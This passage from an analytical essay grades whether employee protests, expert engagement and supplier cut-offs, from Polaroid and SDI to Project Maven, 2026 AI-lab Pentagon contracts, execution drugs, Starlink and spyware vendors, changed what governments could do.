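The nearest example comes from the CIA, where some staff objected in 2003 that it was unethical for James Mitchell, a contract psychologist, to keep taking part in interrogations. Melvin Gravitz, another psychologist who had long worked for the agency, wrote an opinion that the profession's ethics code should be applied flexibly and that protecting the nation was also an ethical obligation. People told Hoffman and colleagues that this opinion allowed Mitchell to continue. If they were right, one expert's approval kept another at work. But the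 case concerned a single contractor in a programme that was already running, and without the opinion the agency might have replaced him or overruled the objections.

Nobody has shown that the larger decisions depended on expert support. Stimson wrote his article after the atomic bombings, and the Pentagon was using psychologists in interrogations before the American Psychological Association approved of it. Expert support clearly made both decisions easier to defend.

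### Cover now, standards later

Critics of engagement argue that experts who join a process lend officials legitimacy even if they lose every argument. For example, the three outsiders on the psychologists' task force failed to get clear limits but went along with the report, partly because Behnke promised a casebook that would supply the details within months. Association leaders then cited their approval as proof that the report was not simply the Pentagon's view. Wessells resigned when the casebook did not appear. In 2011 Behnke produced a 30-page draft and planned to put it online "very quietly".

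The outsiders later told the investigators that a firm dissent might have made a difference. It probably would have spoiled the association's publicity. When Axon board members publicly resigned over the Taser drone, the company halted the project the same day. But the Defense Department had its own psychologists and could have carried on without the association's approval.

Defenders of engagement reply that a public commitment can later be used against those who made it. The task force made such a commitment when it rejected a CIA psychologist's 2004 argument that the ethics code did not apply to national security work. This seemed harmless at the time, and the Pentagon's members did not object. But ten years later, Kelly withdrew the psychologists to protect them from breaking that code.

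Safeguards also leave records. The CIA's rules required interrogators to write down which harsh techniques they used and for how long. Investigators can later use such records to compare what officials promised with what they did, even if lawyers originally wanted the records as evidence of good faith.

This reply is partly right, but the stricter standard came too late to help people detained in 2005. It took ten years, a members' revolt and an outside investigation, and the harsh programmes had ended by then. The association had also handled ethics complaints in ways that protected prominent national security psychologists, so even its existing rules had little effect. A standard is most likely to restrain officials if it names specific practices and someone outside the government can enforce it. The task force's ban on "degrading treatment" met neither condition. The 2015 rules named the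 work that psychologists could not do, and state licensing boards could punish those who did it.

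## Employee protests and refusals: case records, counts and surveys

The psychologists' ban worked because state licensing boards could enforce it. Most software engineers need no licence, so those who object to a government contract must rely on petitions, strikes, resignations or refusing particular work. These all put pressure on the employer first, so each protest has one outcome for the company and another for the state, and the outcome grades apply to the latter.

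### Polaroid and South Africa's passbooks, 1970 to 1977

In 1970 two Black employees of the American instant-camera company Polaroid, photographer Ken Williams and chemist Caroline Hunter, discovered that South Africa's government was using Polaroid products to make photographs for passbooks, the identity documents it forced Africans to carry. African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* describes the protest group they founded. Polaroid's ID-2 system took two colour photographs and issued a plastic card in 30 seconds. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers* put the number of passbooks at 15 million.

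On 8 October 1970 the group demanded that Polaroid withdraw completely from South Africa, as Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid* records. It also wanted the company to make a public statement on apartheid and give its South African profits to liberation movements. Polaroid soon promised to stop supplying the government but refused to leave the country. It kept selling through a local distributor and paid for better wages and education for Black South Africans. Williams left the company, and Polaroid dismissed Hunter.

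In November 1977 a former employee of the distributor revealed that it had been secretly selling Polaroid film to the South African government, and Polaroid ended the relationship. PushBlack's *Two Black Polaroid Employees Fought Apartheid Head On And Became Victors* credits the protests with forcing the company to stop and omits the leak. But the leak was embarrassing mainly because the workers had gotten Polaroid to make a public promise seven years earlier.

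The South African government gave up very little. It kept getting Polaroid's film during the seven years when the company was supposedly refusing to supply it. In early November 1977, before the leak, Prime Minister John Vorster had agreed with leaders of the Black homelands to abolish the passbooks, according to The Press' *Vorster agrees to abolish passbooks* (1977). In a joint statement, they spoke of removing "irritations, problems, and delays", not of ending controls on movement, and the pass laws lasted until 1986. The grade is "no effect" up to 1977 and presumably "moved to another supplier" afterwards.

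### The pledge against missile defence money, 1985 to 1986

University scientists could refuse to work on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) without losing their jobs. In the spring of 1985 the programme's science office began recruiting academics and quickly received about 3,000 inquiries. That June two Cornell physicists, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as Physics Today reported. Physicists at the University of Illinois had a similar petition, and the organisers combined the two.

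The signers withheld their reputations as well as their labour. In a text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), they argued that anyone who took the money would "give legitimacy to this program" while its managers were seeking support in Congress. The Cornell physicist David Mermin thought no disclaimer could cancel the "implicit scientific endorsement" in each application for funds.

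By 13 May 1986, according to Physics Today, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to refuse Star Wars funding, including majorities in 59 physics departments. A press report from that October, quoted with UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), put the total at nearly 7,000. Nearly 60 per cent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments had signed. Agreement was high, but many signatories worked in fields the programme would never have funded, so they gave up little by refusing.

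Reagan had proposed to spend $26 billion over five years, a figure given in Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985). Congress provided less, but the budget kept growing after the pledge:

| Fiscal year | Approximate SDI funding |
|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.4 billion |
| 1986 | $2.7 billion |
| 1987 | $3.2 billion |
| 1988 | $3.6 billion |
| 1989 | $3.7 billion |

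The total is a little over half of what Reagan wanted. The pledge may have helped sceptics in Congress to hold the budget down, but they were also worried about the federal deficit and had heard technical criticism from many other sources, so we cannot tell how much effect it had. The pledge failed as a boycott, because the programme found enough willing researchers to spend its money.

### Google and Project Maven

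The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained software on labelled images to find and classify objects such as vehicles and people, and the software marked them for an analyst to check. Google supplied image-recognition technology and engineers, and described the work as non-offensive. Critics replied that finding a vehicle in a video is an early step towards bombing it.

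In their letter of April 2018, the employees wrote that Google should not be in the business of war. They called on the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. The number of signers rose from 3,000 to about 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. Fortune (2018) reported that technology workers had also started a wider petition aimed at IBM, Microsoft and Amazon.

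On 1 June Google told staff that it would let the contract expire the following March. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but allowed other military work. In October it withdrew from the competition for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

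There is good evidence that the staff changed Google's decision. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. But the contract, which managers hoped would lead to far more, was worth only about $9 million to $15 million at the time. Losing a few sought-after researchers could easily have cost Google more than that.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the most prominent, and by 2025 the ceiling on its main Maven contract was about $1.3 billion. In 2024 an American official said the technology had helped to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The protest may have delayed the programme somewhat and lost it some talent, but the case is graded "moved to another supplier".

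Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Unlike the psychologists' ethics code, the pledge had no outside body to enforce it. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told the magazine that Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protest. The closures were apparently meant to make another protest harder to organise.

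### Amazon's face recognition and Google's Nimbus contract

Amazon employees had less success than Google's at first. In June 2018 they asked the company to stop selling Rekognition, its face-recognition software, to police. Amazon kept selling it until June 2020, when it announced a one-year moratorium on police use, which it later extended indefinitely. The announcement came about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Employees, and researchers who had found racial and gender bias in such software, had helped to make the issue prominent, but the timing suggests that the national protests over policing prompted the moratorium. Police forces could still buy face recognition from other firms, so the outcome for the state is closest to "moved to another supplier".

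The Israeli government gave its suppliers less room to yield. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to provide it with cloud computing under Project Nimbus, worth $1.2 billion. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, the contract stipulated that neither company could shut down its services or deny them to particular government bodies. In April 2024 Google employees staged sit-ins at offices in New York and California to demand an end to the contract. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract, so the protest had no effect on the state. (Microsoft did cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025, under different circumstances.)

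Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work, but Breese cites leaked training materials showing that Israeli ministries, including the defence ministry, could use Google's full set of AI tools. Unlike in 2018, when Google only had to wait for a contract to expire, its executives would have had to break one to satisfy the protesters, even if they agreed with them.

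### The 2026 letter and OpenAI's contract

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of its competitors then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse too. More than 200 had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported just over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google employees. Fortune (2026) put the number at nearly 900 by 10 March.

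Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 27 February that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). Late that day OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Many employees were angry, and one researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was "worth it".

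On 2 March OpenAI announced additional contract language against domestic surveillance. Altman said the company should not have rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Pressure from staff probably contributed to the change, but it was not the only pressure on the company. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) describes criticism from lawyers and policy researchers, and customers switching to Anthropic's Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store. Because this all happened over a single weekend, nobody can say how much the employees' letter added.

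The Pentagon may also have given up little. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. If that was true, the revision restricted something the government did not intend to do. The new wording also left the terms on autonomous weapons, the letter's other subject, unchanged. OpenAI changed its contract, at least on paper, but the effect on the state cannot be determined. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that the parties had not yet signed the revised version as of 3 March.

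Answering questions from employees that day, Altman told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Pentagon would listen to the company's expertise on how to apply the technology but did not want opinions on whether particular military actions were good ideas. He gave the U.S. strike on Iran and the U.S. operation in Venezuela as examples and told staff, "You don't get to weigh in on that," as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

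Attlee and Adenauer drew much the same line between technical advice and political judgment for their physicists. This distinction fits the prediction that technical objections have more effect than moral ones, although here the customer had announced the rule in advance. Altman was also thinking about substitution, warning that Elon Musk's company xAI could tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the controversy.

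### Google's classified contract

Google employees asked for more than OpenAI employees got. The Decoder reported that in February more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits as Anthropic's. In April about 600 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject all classified military work. They argued that Google could not see or stop harmful uses on a classified network. According to Quartz (2026), the signers included more than 18 senior staff, some of them vice presidents, and wanted a permanent ethics board that included employees.

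*Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes an organiser who described "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind", Google's main AI laboratory. Organisers tend to believe their cause has wide support, and many employees apparently did not know about the negotiations. News that Google had signed the contract appeared the day after the staff letter. The company then told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures, with no visible effect on the contract.

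The protest did not change Google's decision or the state's. Several things had changed since Maven. Layoffs had made technology workers easier to intimidate, and Google had fewer internal forums where they could organise. Google could also see that the government was trying to exclude Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Most importantly, the Pentagon had alternatives. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May named eight companies with agreements for classified networks. If Google had refused, seven would have remained.

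Resignations followed over the next six months. A Google director left in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The departure of Alex Turner, a safety researcher, became public in July (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal from inside. Another AI researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left in October and told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its models (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, stopped work the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

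Liguori won a concession from Google after she spoke publicly despite a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. In early November, a Google executive told British staff that it would not enforce the ban against former employees who criticised it. The concession did not affect the military contracts, but it makes resigning a more useful form of protest because employees who leave can explain why with less fear of a lawsuit.

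Other DeepMind staff are seeking leverage through a union. In May, 98 per cent of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for recognition (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). They want Google to restore its weapons pledge, set up independent ethics oversight and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google declined voluntary recognition but offered talks through a mediator (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November, two unions applied to the British government's Central Arbitration Committee for a ballot covering about 1,000 staff (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

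On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected a vote on union recognition soon. Winning it may not give the union a say over military contracts, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Steinhorn reports that, according to Google's lawyers, staff cannot use recognition to negotiate over which contracts the company accepts. A recognised union would still make it easier to organise a refusal.

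### What counts of protests can show

Databases of worker protests seem to avoid the bias towards famous cases, but their numbers depend heavily on how the compilers code each event. Collective Action in Tech, one such database, dates the Polaroid campaign to 8 October 1970 and counts only its two founders as the workers involved. The entry's description mentions a rally and a boycott, and the dispute lasted seven years. A compiler could reasonably have entered it as several actions with many more participants, which would change both the number of protests and their average size.

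"Success" is harder still to code. A compiler who looks at company policy will enter Maven as a victory, while one who looks at the Pentagon's drone programme will enter it as a defeat. The difference is obvious when the cases above are set side by side:

| Protest | People counted | Company's decision | State's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid, 1970–77 | 2 founders | Promised to stop supplying the government; ended sales in 1977 | No effect, then probably moved |
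| Missile defence pledge, 1985–86 | About 6,500 by May 1986 | Not applicable | Cannot be told |
| Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signers | Let the contract expire | Moved to another supplier |
| Amazon, 2018–20 | Not comparable | Stopped police sales after two years | Closest to moved |
| Nimbus, 2024 | About 50 dismissed | Kept the contract | No effect |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Nearly 900 signers, mostly from Google in early counts | Added limits | Cannot be told |
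| Google, 2026 | About 1,000 signers | Signed the contract | No effect |

Companies at least partly met protesters' demands in four of the six cases that involved a company. No government is known to have given up a capability in any of the seven cases. These are well-known cases chosen for their importance, so four out of six is not an estimate of how often protests succeed. If anything, it is probably too high, because petitions that management ignores in the first week rarely become famous. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes looking for an alternative to petitioning against Google's work for the Department of Homeland Security, because the company had already ignored a large petition.

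The number of signers does not predict the result. The physicists were the largest group, but their effect is the least certain, while two Polaroid employees started a campaign that eventually ended the company's business in South Africa.

### Why saying one would resign predicts little

The best-known surveys of AI professionals on military work are a poor guide to opinion in 2026, because they came before the war in Ukraine, the commercial success of chatbots and the layoffs that followed. In 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Most were strongly opposed to colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less opposed to other military applications, especially logistics. In 2020 Aiken, Kagan and Page reported on a survey of 160 people in the American AI industry. Only about a quarter had a negative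 view of working on projects funded by the Defense Department. The 98 per cent vote at DeepMind is more recent, but only union members took part.

The 2019 and 2020 results suggest that employees object to particular uses more than to the military as a customer. This makes it harder to organise against general-purpose models, because the same Gemini model can schedule trucks or help choose targets, and staff who would refuse to build a weapon may never know that they have helped with one.

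The main problem with surveys, which better design would not solve, is that employees can say they would resign without giving anything up. Those who do resign can lose their salary, unvested shares and sometimes a visa. About 4,000 people signed the Maven letter and about a dozen, or 0.3 per cent, left. The signers had not promised to resign, but the gap shows that one can infer little from a signature about whether the signer will resign.

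Suppose 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 engineers say they would resign over a contract, and 5 per cent of those 300 do. If the laboratory normally loses 100 people a year, these 15 resignations equal about eight weeks of turnover, and management can probably replace them. The loss would be much more serious if all 15 came from one small team whose work nobody else could take over. A survey would need to ask who would leave, when, and whether they would go together.

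Resignations also remove the employees who object most. Liguori took part in the union campaign at DeepMind before she resigned, so she cannot vote in its ballot. Those who remain may be just as worried, but on average they have shown more willingness to tolerate the contract.

DeepMind's staff may still be unusually hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the company has avoided layoffs there for years because it fears losing researchers. A strike vote, or a signed refusal to work on a named project, would give management better evidence than any survey, since the people involved would be risking something. Either action alone would have little effect on the Pentagon, which could turn to another of its eight suppliers. Liguori imagined a simultaneous strike by the people behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, which would avoid that problem, but she told Steinhorn she was not saying that one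 was close.

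## Suppliers that restricted or cut off government customers

A supplier can refuse to sell to a government or switch off something it has already sold. Researchers usually know the date of either step, so they can treat it as a rough natural experiment, comparing the government's conduct before and after and checking whether it found a substitute. The comparison is imperfect because suppliers tend to act during a scandal or a war, when the government may be changing course for other reasons.

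### Execution drugs

American states that execute prisoners by lethal injection depend on drugs that hospitals also use, and their attempts to buy these drugs have left the longest record of suppliers restricting government customers. At the start of 2011, 34 of the 35 states using this method relied on the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). Its only American manufacturer, Hospira, planned to make it in Italy after a shortage that had delayed executions in California and Oklahoma. The Italian authorities wanted proof that prisons would never use it in executions, the Associated Press (2011) reported. Hospira could not guarantee this and abandoned the drug in January 2011. The pressure came from another government, and hospitals lost the anaesthetic too. German drug companies soon agreed to block exports to the United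 States at their health minister's request (Stafford, Chemistry World).

Some states had already found a substitute. In December 2010 Oklahoma executed a man with pentobarbital, a sedative that vets use to put down animals (CHEManager (2011)). A representative of the Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, learned of this from reporters. She said in Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* that Lundbeck had objected to Oklahoma but that legally "we can't control that". From July 2011 the company sold the drug through a distributor that refused orders from prisons in states with active death chambers, and it made other buyers promise not to resell it. The European Union restricted exports of both drugs in December 2011. In 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, closed the last open-market source of approved execution drugs.

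States responded by turning to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and can supply pentobarbital without its usual manufacturer. Texas began doing this in 2013. Other states tried midazolam, a weaker sedative. Many also passed laws hiding their suppliers' names, which made it harder for manufacturers and campaigners to know whom to pressure. The Intercept (2025) reports that legislatures have kept expanding secrecy and adding execution methods. In January 2024 Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen, which the prisoner breathes through a mask until he dies from lack of oxygen. One nitrogen execution in 2025 lasted nearly 40 minutes, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). Nitrogen is a common industrial gas with many producers, so a boycott would be much harder to organise.

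| Year | Executions | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | Modern peak, with thiopental easy to buy |
| 2010 | 46 | First shortages |
| 2011 | 43 | Hospira stops production and states switch to pentobarbital |
| 2013 | 39 | Texas turns to a compounding pharmacy |
| 2016 | 20 | Pfizer restricts its drugs |
| 2021 | 11 | Covid-19 pandemic |
| 2024 | 25 | First nitrogen execution |
| 2025 | 47 | Florida alone executes 19 people |

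Executions had already halved before Hospira withdrew, so the shortage can explain only part of the decline. Falling death sentences are only a limited explanation for the years after 2010, because executions come long after sentencing. Juries returned only 22 death verdicts in 2025, down from a peak of 325, but the people executed that year had spent an average of 27 years on death row (Newser's *US Executions Hit 15-Year High in 2025* (2025)). Most of those executed between 2011 and 2016 had been sentenced in the 1990s, when juries still often imposed the death penalty.

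The effect of litigation is harder to separate from the effect of supply because each change of drug gave prisoners a new reason to sue. Judges sometimes halted executions while they considered the new method. This source of delay has weakened. The Supreme Court upheld the use of midazolam in 2015 and refused every request to postpone an execution in 2025.

The shortage affected states differently. Texas executed 17 people in 2010, 13 in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 16 in 2013, so losing thiopental barely slowed it. Louisiana had no executions for 15 years because it could not get the drugs, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. It then used nitrogen in 2025. South Carolina stopped executions in 2011, passed a secrecy law in 2023, obtained pentobarbital and resumed in 2024.

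The 2025 jump in executions had more to do with politics than with new drug supplies, since Florida had been able to get drugs for years. In Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026), the Death Penalty Information Center's director attributed the jump to the Trump administration's enthusiasm and the acquiescence of some state officials. Florida's governor blamed a backlog. By mid-2026, only four states had carried out executions that year, for a total of 16, down from 25 at the same point in 2025 (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026).

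The manufacturers' restrictions are graded "narrowed or delayed". They stopped executions for a decade or more in a few states, but states determined to continue usually found another drug or method.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has far more control over its customers than a drug manufacturer does, because it can block a terminal for its Starlink satellite internet service by location or speed long after delivering it. In September 2022 Ukraine asked for coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune (2023)).

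Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that it had never been on (Snopes, 2023), and Isaacson conceded the mistake. According to the Washington Post's correction, quoted in Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military’s Access*, Musk had disabled coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast before the attack began and then declined to activate it. In both Musk's account and the correction, he refused to provide coverage that Ukraine did not already have there. SpaceX was supplying terminals free at the time, with no military contract. Ukrainian sea drones attacked the fleet at Sevastopol that October, so the refusal delayed such an attack by about a month.

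Three people later told Reuters that Musk had ordered an engineer to shut down Starlink coverage near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, while Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces there (Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, according to the Reuters report in The Asian Age (2025). Ukraine still recaptured the area in November 2022.

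The American government responded to Musk's restrictions by paying for control. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in 2023 that future contracts should state more explicitly that the military might use what it bought in war (Fortune (2023)). Isaacson said that Musk had handed some terminals to the Pentagon to avoid responsibility for the war (Militarnyi's *SpaceX relinquishes control of ‘Ukrainian’ Starlink terminals to Pentagon*). By December 2024, two Pentagon contracts gave 3,000 Ukrainian terminals access to Starshield, SpaceX's encrypted military service (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024)). The simple bargaining illustration left out the option of paying to remove a restriction.

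The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from Russia, which was never an authorised customer. Its troops had obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries and fitted them to drones. Early in February 2026, at the request of Ukraine's defence minister, SpaceX blocked every terminal in Ukraine that was not on the ministry's list of approved users (The Star (2026)). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that this was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. The Russian army was still gaining ground in several places that month, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute.

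Russia had nothing comparable to switch to. One of its own satellite systems could send only short text messages, and another was slow because its satellites orbited much higher than Starlink's (Carnegie Endowment (2026)). The army began issuing terminals for the slower kind of satellite, but front-line units could not get stable video from them, according to Ukrainian intercepts reported in Euromaidan Press' *It’s ass*. Russia also launched the first 16 satellites of a low-orbit network called Rassvet, which needs 200 to 250 for stable use (Euromaidan Press' *After SpaceX cuts off Starlink access, Russia launches first 16 satellites*). In August, *Russia builds Rassvet satellite network to replace lost Starlink access* (Aris (2026)) described the network as still under construction. The grade is "narrowed or delayed", and Ukraine's government deserves much of the credit because it asked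 for the block and drew up the list.

Ukraine faced restrictions again in October 2026, when drones using Starshield began losing their connection above 160 kilometres per hour, about half the speed at which some had been flying. Musk said SpaceX had closed a "loophole" that let Ukraine use the civilian Starlink service for offensive strikes, in breach of its terms. A Ukrainian presidential adviser replied that the civilian service already cut out at 70 to 90 kilometres per hour, too slow for such strikes (ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026)).

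Nobody has established who ordered the Starshield limit. Musk said the US government controlled the service. Reuters' sources said the order came from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* instead attributed the decision to Musk. A senior American official denied that President Trump had asked for it. Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil facilities, and nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate (Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*).

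President Zelensky said on 24 October that the service was back to the speeds Ukraine needed. But in November a Ukrainian official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of a new cap, and SpaceX replied that nothing had changed (Katola 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). Soldiers told Newsweek in mid-November that the limit was still in place (Cook 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*).

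The limit plainly interfered with Ukraine's operations, but its effect as a supplier's restriction is graded "cannot be told" because the White House may have given the order. If it did, one government was restraining another and SpaceX only carried out the order. Ukraine gets Starshield through a contract with the US government that expires in 2027, so it may face the same problem in the next negotiation (The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026)).

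### Microsoft and Unit 8200

An Israeli intelligence unit seems to have replaced Microsoft within days, whereas Ukraine could not easily replace Starlink. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Associated Press had examined the Israeli military's use of Azure in February 2025, and Microsoft had faced staff protests, after which about a dozen employees were fired or arrested (The New Arab).

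Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company also promised not to look at customers' data, so its investigators checked only its own business records, such as accounts and emails. Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including that the unit used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. He acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get. On 25 September the company disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

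By then the recordings had apparently gone. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Guardian's sources said the unit, known as Unit 8200, had moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. The case is probably graded "moved to another supplier", although the unit may have lost some AI services that were harder to replace. The Guardian's first article seems to have prompted the move, since Microsoft did not act until seven weeks later.

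### Cellebrite, Paragon and who finds the misuse

Surveillance companies also tend to learn of misuse from outsiders. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces a tool for unlocking phones and copying their contents. In February 2024 Serbian police stopped the journalist Slaviša Milanov in traffic and took his phone. When he got it back, he noticed that its settings had changed. He took the phone to Amnesty International's Security Lab, which found traces of Cellebrite's tool and of Serbian-made spyware (The Record).

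Amnesty published its findings in December 2024, and Cellebrite (2024) promised to investigate. On 25 December the authorities detained a student activist whose phone was also unlocked with the tool, according to the SHARE Foundation (2025), a Serbian digital rights group. Two months later Cellebrite stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products, without naming them. The company evidently could cut customers off, but it did so only after Amnesty had investigated.

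The effect of the company's withdrawal on Serbian surveillance cannot be determined, because the police could still use their own spyware and perhaps other companies' tools. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) called for a halt to all exports of such technology until the country had independent oversight, which suggests that Amnesty did not consider one company's withdrawal sufficient.

In January 2025, WhatsApp notified about 90 people that someone had targeted them with Graphite, spyware that the Israeli-founded company Paragon sells to governments. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage. Paragon said it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to check whether an agency had used Graphite against him, and that it ended its contracts in Italy when they declined (Il Sole 24 Ore). The government said the decision to end them was mutual. Officials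 also argued that giving Paragon access to the logs would expose secret information, according to TechNadu's *Spyware Maker Paragon Cuts Ties with Italian Government Amid Graphite Scandal*.

The parliamentary committee that oversees Italian intelligence found that the agencies had used Graphite against two activists who worked with migrants at sea, and the committee considered this lawful (International IDEA (2025)). Prosecutors later confirmed that someone had also targeted Cancellato. Paragon could withdraw Graphite, but it could not investigate without records held by the customer it suspected. Italy lost access to Graphite, and it is not publicly known whether it bought a replacement, so this grade is also "cannot be told".

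### The Canadian reactor

Canada learned much earlier that a promise of peaceful use means little when the supplier has no control over how its technology is used. In 1956 it agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as part of an aid programme. The agreement allowed only peaceful uses (Nonpro Archive, *CIRUS Reactor*, 1956), but it included minimal safeguards, and a reactor of this type produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. India insisted that nuclear explosions could be peaceful, for example in engineering. By 1968 Canadian officials were worried that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive.

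India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, and called it a "peaceful" explosion. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says India has since admitted to testing a weapon design. Canada ended all nuclear cooperation with India in response, but could not take back the reactor, which remained India's main source of plutonium for weapons until a larger one opened in the 1980s (Arms Control Wonk, 2005). The peaceful-use clause in the supply agreement did not prevent the test, and it gave India a reason to describe the explosion as peaceful, which made the breach easier to deny.

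### Visibility, control and substitution

| Case | Could the supplier see the use? | Could it stop use after delivery? | How soon did a substitute appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution drugs | Seldom, because of resellers and secrecy laws | No, it could only refuse new sales | Months in some states, over a decade in others |
| Starlink, Russian troops | Partly, from terminals' locations | Yes | Poor substitutes soon, with a better one unfinished in August 2026 |
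| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | It could see storage use but not content | Yes | Apparently days |
| Cellebrite, Serbia | Only after Amnesty's report | Yes | Not known |
| Paragon, Italy | Not without the customer's logs | Yes | Not known |
| Canadian reactor | It had suspicions by 1968 | No | India did not need one |

Suppliers that kept control of their product after delivery could cut off a customer quickly, but the effect tended to last longer when the customer had trouble finding a replacement. Microsoft could disable an account as easily as SpaceX could block a terminal, but Unit 8200 could store its recordings with another company, while Russia could not quickly buy a few hundred low-orbit satellites elsewhere. Drug manufacturers had much less control than either company, yet they delayed some executions for years because the states involved struggled to find another source.

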